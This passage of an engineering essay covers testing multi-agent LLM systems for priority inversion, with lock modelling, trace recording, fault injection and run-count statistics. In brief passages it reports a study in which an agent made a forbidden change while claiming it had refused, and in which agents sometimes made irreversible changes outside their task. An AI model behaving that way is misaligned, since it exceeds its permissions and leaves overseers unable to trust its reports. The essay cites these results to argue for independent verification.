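Khan's proofs do not cover whether a waiting agent ever gets its turn. *TraceFix* (2026), which uses TLC to repair coordination protocols for agents, checks for deadlock and for locks that nobody releases. It deliberately does not require every task to finish, because that would rule out correct protocols in which a reviewer may reject work repeatedly.

An urgent agent needs a stronger guarantee, which the designer can express as a limit on a counter. Parakhin used a rule of this form to limit how many steps an agent could take before refreshing its copy of a document. For waiting, the counter has to measure time. Lamport's method adds an action called Tick, which moves the clock forward. For the guard agent, each Tick could represent one minute:

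```
Tick:
  allowed only if no lease or final deadline has reached zero
  waited[a] rises by 1 for every urgent agent a that is waiting
  remaining work falls by 1 for every agent now being served
  every lease and final deadline falls by 1

BoundedWait ==
  \A a \in Urgent : waited[a] <= MaxWait[a]
```

The last two lines mean that no urgent agent ever waits longer than its limit. The guard agent's limit is the 8 minutes its deadline leaves for waiting. The counter must cover the whole rollback, because if it restarted at each lock, three waits of 4 minutes would pass the test despite totaling 12 minutes.

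The condition on the first line of Tick prevents time from advancing until the model handles an expired lease. But a mistake in the model can then stop the clock altogether, so an agent never exceeds its limit. Lamport therefore recommends also checking that time can always advance.

The model should let an alert arrive at any moment, let any lock holder crash, and keep the build agents always busy. If the designer had chosen plain priority inheritance, TLC would find the 11-minute wait when all three locks are taken. Removing a protection on purpose is a useful test, because if the checker still finds no fault, it is probably checking the wrong thing. Parakhin did this by removing the step that tells other agents their copies are out of date.

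Agents may not follow a protocol even when it is correct. *TraceFix* notes that they can bring back a deadlock by carrying out steps in a different order, so the designer also has to measure the real system.

### Defining and recording an inversion event

When many agents run in parallel, a lower-priority agent is nearly always getting served somewhere while an urgent one waits. To find the waits that matter, the designer needs a narrower definition. An inversion event is an interval during which an urgent agent waits while a lower-priority agent that it does not depend on is served. Three conditions make this measurable:

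- The urgent agent has requested something and has not yet received it.
- A resource is serving a lower-priority agent, and either the urgent agent or an agent it depends on is waiting for that resource.
- The urgent agent is not waiting for the lower-priority agent's lock or output, directly or through a chain of other agents.

In the earlier case where thirty coding agents crowded the model server, the rollback agent waited 280 seconds. The documentation agent was using the model for 40 of those seconds, which is ordinary blocking. For the other 240, the server was handling the coding agents' calls, and those seconds count as inversion events.

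To find these intervals, software needs the following times:

| Activity | Times to record | Where to record them |
|---|---|---|
| Rollback | Alert raised, previous release restored | Monitoring system and live service |
| Lock | Requested, granted, released or expired | Lock manager |
| Model call | Sent, admitted, started, finished | Gateway and model server |
| Tool call | Queued, started, took effect | Tool server |
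| Safety check | Submitted, answered | Safety gate |
| Refused call | Refused, tried again | Gateway |

Each record also needs the agent's identity, its current task, its own priority, and any priority it has inherited. The machines' clocks have to agree closely, or a wait may appear to end before it began. A customer of a hosted model often can't learn when the server started a call, so has to estimate the queueing time by comparing the call's duration with that of calls made when the service was quiet.

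*Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (Seyedghorban, Klimov and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that records much of this through OpenTelemetry, an open standard for tracing programs. The tool creates a timed record, called a span, for each agent step, message, tool call and model call. The main fields listed in the paper do not include locks or priorities, so a designer would have to add those.

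Tests for priority inversion need to record the time an agent spends waiting separately from the time it spends working. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Agentic Executions Fail*, added delays of about 15 seconds to agent systems and compared the traces with those of undisturbed runs. For tool calls, the recorded time typically rose by 15.0 seconds. For requests from one agent to another, the change ranged from a 3-second decrease to a 26-second increase, because the recorded time also included the second agent's work, which varied from run to run.

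Ordinary software should search the traces for inversion events, because comparing timestamps does not require a language model. When Zhang, Li and colleagues asked language models to identify which of ten faults a trace contained, the best model, DeepSeek-v4-pro, was right 24.8 percent of the time. Newer models may do better, and the test used single traces without an undisturbed run for comparison.

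The agents' transcripts can't replace these records. Khan tested LangGraph, a widely used framework, with five database setup tools that had to run in order. GPT-4o mini requested several at once, and in 22 of 30 turns they took effect in the wrong order. In some runs, the simulated system sent live traffic to a database that did not exist yet. The transcripts still listed the results in the intended order because the framework sorted them that way.

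Linux now has an automatic check that comes close to this definition, described in the Linux kernel documentation's *Real-time application monitors*. The check reports whenever a lower-priority thread wakes a real-time thread, which suggests that the real-time thread was waiting for the other. It exempts some locks that use priority inheritance, and developers still have to judge whether each warning matters. A lock manager for agents could similarly flag every lock that passes from a low-priority agent to the guard agent.

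Some failures produce no inversion event. If a lock holder has crashed, or the budget has run out for every agent, the urgent agent waits while no agent is served. The designer therefore also has to measure the total wait.

### Forcing the worst case

Waiting for a rare combination of events takes too long. JPL's engineers reproduced the Pathfinder fault by running the spacecraft's activities repeatedly, but they already had a recording tool and knew the fault existed. *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026), a study of communication between agents, recommends fault injection for problems that are too rare, too dependent on timing or too dangerous to wait for. In fault injection, the tester deliberately causes the fault and observes what happens.

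Real-time programmers already test priority inheritance in this way. Ubuntu's *pip_stress* describes a program that deliberately creates the classic inversion with a low-, a medium- and a high-priority process. Williams's *pi_stress* (2006) describes another program, which runs ten groups of threads that deadlock if inheritance fails. This program can also starve critical parts of the computer it runs on. A company should therefore test on a copy of its system, with a separate model account that has the same limits, so the test does not use up the real guard agent's reserve.

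For the guard agent, the full test would run in this order:

1. Let the documentation agent take the deployment lock and change some settings, then pause or crash it.
2. Fill the model queue with build agents' calls, and keep it full.
3. Let background agents use up their share of the rate limit and budget.
4. Delay the safety check, or stop it from answering.
5. Raise the alert, and measure the time until the live service is running the previous release.
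6. Resume the documentation agent if it was only paused, and let it try to write.

The tester should first run each fault alone, to show which protection fails, and then combine them. Suppose the documentation agent crashes just after renewing its lease. Taking back the lock, undoing the changes and rolling back can then use the full 10 minutes, so the guard agent finishes just in time. If the model server is also full and does not interrupt running calls, the guard agent's six calls can wait another minute in total. Each test would pass alone, but the combined test would take 11 minutes. Shortening the lease can't fix this, because it would have to fall to 4 minutes, leaving the documentation agent no time to spare. Letting the server interrupt running calls would solve the problem, as would reducing the guard agent's calls from six to one.

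Android's engineers tried locks that give up after a set time, but found that the total delay could become too long when several unrelated locks timed out one after another. A test should therefore make every timeout on the guard agent's path expire in the same run.

The alert should arrive at different points in the holder's work, including just after it takes the lock and just before releasing it. The length of each fault also matters, because retrying may solve a temporary fault but only uses up the time before the deadline during a permanent one. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026) presents a test tool that can make a fault permanent, temporary or intermittent.

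Pausing a lock holder tests whether the system stays safe when a lease expires. Jepsen, which tests databases for such faults, had five processes update a shared set of numbers using etcd locks with two-second leases. When it paused processes every five seconds, the system lost about 18 percent of the updates it had confirmed. With short leases, two processes sometimes held the same lock even when no machine had failed. Step 6 of the guard agent's test checks for this fault, and the gateway should reject the write that arrives after the lease has expired.

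Test crashes need careful timing, because a tool call may already have taken effect when the agent stops. Xu (2026), in *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, crashed agents or repeated their actions at chosen points and used a separate record at the target to see what had happened. In 200 cases, three simpler systems each repeated an action 117 times. A complete system, which gave every action a fixed identity and checked the target after a crash, never did. When Xu turned off that check, the system still repeated nothing, but in all 100 crashes that followed a completed action, it could not determine whether the action had happened. A guard agent that could not determine this would not know which release was running.

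Xu's complete system also did not mark an action as finished until it had saved a record of it. When saving the record failed, 75 of 100 actions remained unresolved. The guard agent's test should include a log that stops accepting entries, and the company has to decide in advance whether a rollback may finish without a log entry.

A small delay can lengthen a long conversation between agents by much more than the delay itself. Seyedghorban and colleagues delayed one model call by a second in ChatDev, a system in which agents write software together. The job took 48 seconds longer on average, with a median increase of 14 seconds. Delaying a message by a second instead added 59 seconds on average, with a median of about 7. The gaps between averages and medians suggest that a few runs account for much of the effect. Some of it may also be ordinary variation, since if a job happened to run a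 minute longer, the one-second delay would seem to have grown sixtyfold. Testers therefore need repeated runs without faults for comparison.

### Setting pass criteria

Pass criteria should use the longest wait and the 99th percentile, the time within which 99 percent of runs finish, because an average can hide runs that miss the deadline. If 97 rollbacks take 3 minutes and three take 40 minutes, the average is 4.1 minutes, well within the deadline, even though three bad releases kept running for half an hour too long.

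For the guard agent, the criteria could be:

| Measure | Requirement | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Longest time from alert to restored release | 10 minutes | The deadline |
| Longest total wait | 8 minutes | The rollback takes 2 minutes |
| 99th-percentile wait while the lock holder is working normally | 5 minutes | The slowest holder needs 4, which leaves 1 for queues |
| Longest inversion event at the model server | 10 seconds | One call may already be running |
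| Refused model calls | None | The reserve should cover them all |
| Previous release restored | In every run | The live service must confirm it |

The tester should apply these criteria to each fault separately, because many easy runs would otherwise hide failures in the hard ones. A run that never finishes counts as a failure, and leaving it out would understate the longest wait.

The test has to check the result on the live service because an agent's report can be wrong. Khurdi (2026), in *No Task Fails Every Time*, tested agents with a change they were not allowed to make without approval. In 12 of 16 runs, Llama 3.3 70B made a forbidden change while saying it had refused.

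### How many runs are enough

Khurdi's main result is that a single test could easily miss damage that a model causes only on some runs. The study ran nine models on 20 office tasks, with 2,128 runs in total, and restored the database before each one. Software compared the database before and after each run to find damage, meaning irreversible changes outside the task. No model caused damage on every run of any task. For 13 combinations of model and task that sometimes caused damage, a single run looked clean 80 percent of the time on average.

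Claude Opus 4.6, the most capable model in the study, caused damage on only one task, in 5 of 32 runs. At that rate, a single test misses the fault 84 percent of the time, so one successful rollback is weak evidence that the fault is absent. A tester needs about 18 runs to reduce the chance of missing it to 5 percent. Khurdi designed the tasks so that damage would occur sometimes but not always, so these figures do not measure how often agents cause damage in everyday work.

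If a fault occurs in a fraction *p* of runs, the probability of seeing no failures in *n* independent runs is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this to 5 percent gives the highest failure rate that is still consistent with a clean test at 95 percent confidence:

```
upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)
```

| Runs without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Chance of missing a fault that occurs in 1% of runs |
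|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 99% |
| 10 | 26% | 90% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 74% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 37% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 5% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | Almost zero |

Even after 30 rollbacks without a failure, the true failure rate could still be nearly one in ten. With a small sample, a tester can reliably detect only a large difference between two designs, such as the fall in Gemini 2.5 Flash's deadlock rate from 90 percent to zero in *DPBench*.

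About 300 runs are also the minimum for testing the 99th percentile. If all of them finish within 10 minutes, the tester can be 95 percent confident that at least 99 percent of rollbacks under the same conditions would too. At 10 minutes each, 300 runs take 50 hours one after another, or 5 hours on ten separate copies of the system. Copies that share a model server or rate limit will slow one another down, so each copy needs its own.

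If one run fails, the upper bound after 300 runs rises to about 1.6 percent. The tester should then find the cause, fix it and restart the count, because the earlier clean runs tested a different system.

The formula assumes the runs are independent. Repeating the same prompt, lock order and alert time may produce nearly the same run 300 times. Xu ran 7,513 trials on each of two operating systems, but the trials reused 96 model responses containing only 42 different actions. Reusing responses was a sensible way to compare recovery systems, but it gives much less evidence about the range of things agents might do. For the guard agent, each run should start from a restored copy of the system, with new model responses and a different alert time.

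### After release

Jepsen says its tests can "prove the presence of bugs, but not their absence". A bound of 1 percent applies only to the conditions the tester created. On Pathfinder, the real data rates exceeded the tested ones. A company can't reproduce the load that other customers will put on a hosted model, and it may not know about a lock inside a component it has bought. A new model version can also change how long agents hold locks, so the company should repeat the tests after changing a model, a prompt, a tool or a lock rule.

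Real alerts are too rare to reveal a problem in time. With two rollbacks a year, even five years without a failure would leave an upper bound of 26 percent on the failure rate. The company can gather more evidence through regular drills, in which it publishes a harmless faulty release to a test service and lets the guard agent roll it back. The test service must use the same lock manager, gateway and model server as the real one. A year of successful weekly drills lowers the bound to 5.6 percent, if conditions have stayed much the same.

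Between drills, the lock manager can estimate how long a rollback would have waited if an alert had arrived at a given moment. If it picks one random moment in each minute and later calculates the wait from the actual lock release times, it collects 1,440 estimates a day without interrupting any work. These estimates leave out delays at the model server, which the company can measure by occasionally sending a short call at the guard agent's priority.

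The company should also watch for signs that a limit no longer holds:

| Warning sign | Likely problem | Response |
|---|---|---|
| The documentation agent holds its lock for more than 4 minutes | The estimate behind the lease is out of date | Shorten the work under the lock, or recalculate the lease |
| Inversion events occur among ordinary agents | A queue is ignoring inherited priorities | Fix it before the guard agent needs the same queue |
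| The provider refuses a test call at the guard agent's priority | Other agents are using the reserve, or the provider is short of capacity | Check the caps, and switch to another model if necessary |
| The slowest 1 percent of safety checks take longer | The gate is close to its capacity | Add checkers |

Ordinary agents use the same locks and queues every day, so their inversions are often the earliest warning of a problem. The company should investigate the longest inversions first, even if they delayed nothing urgent.
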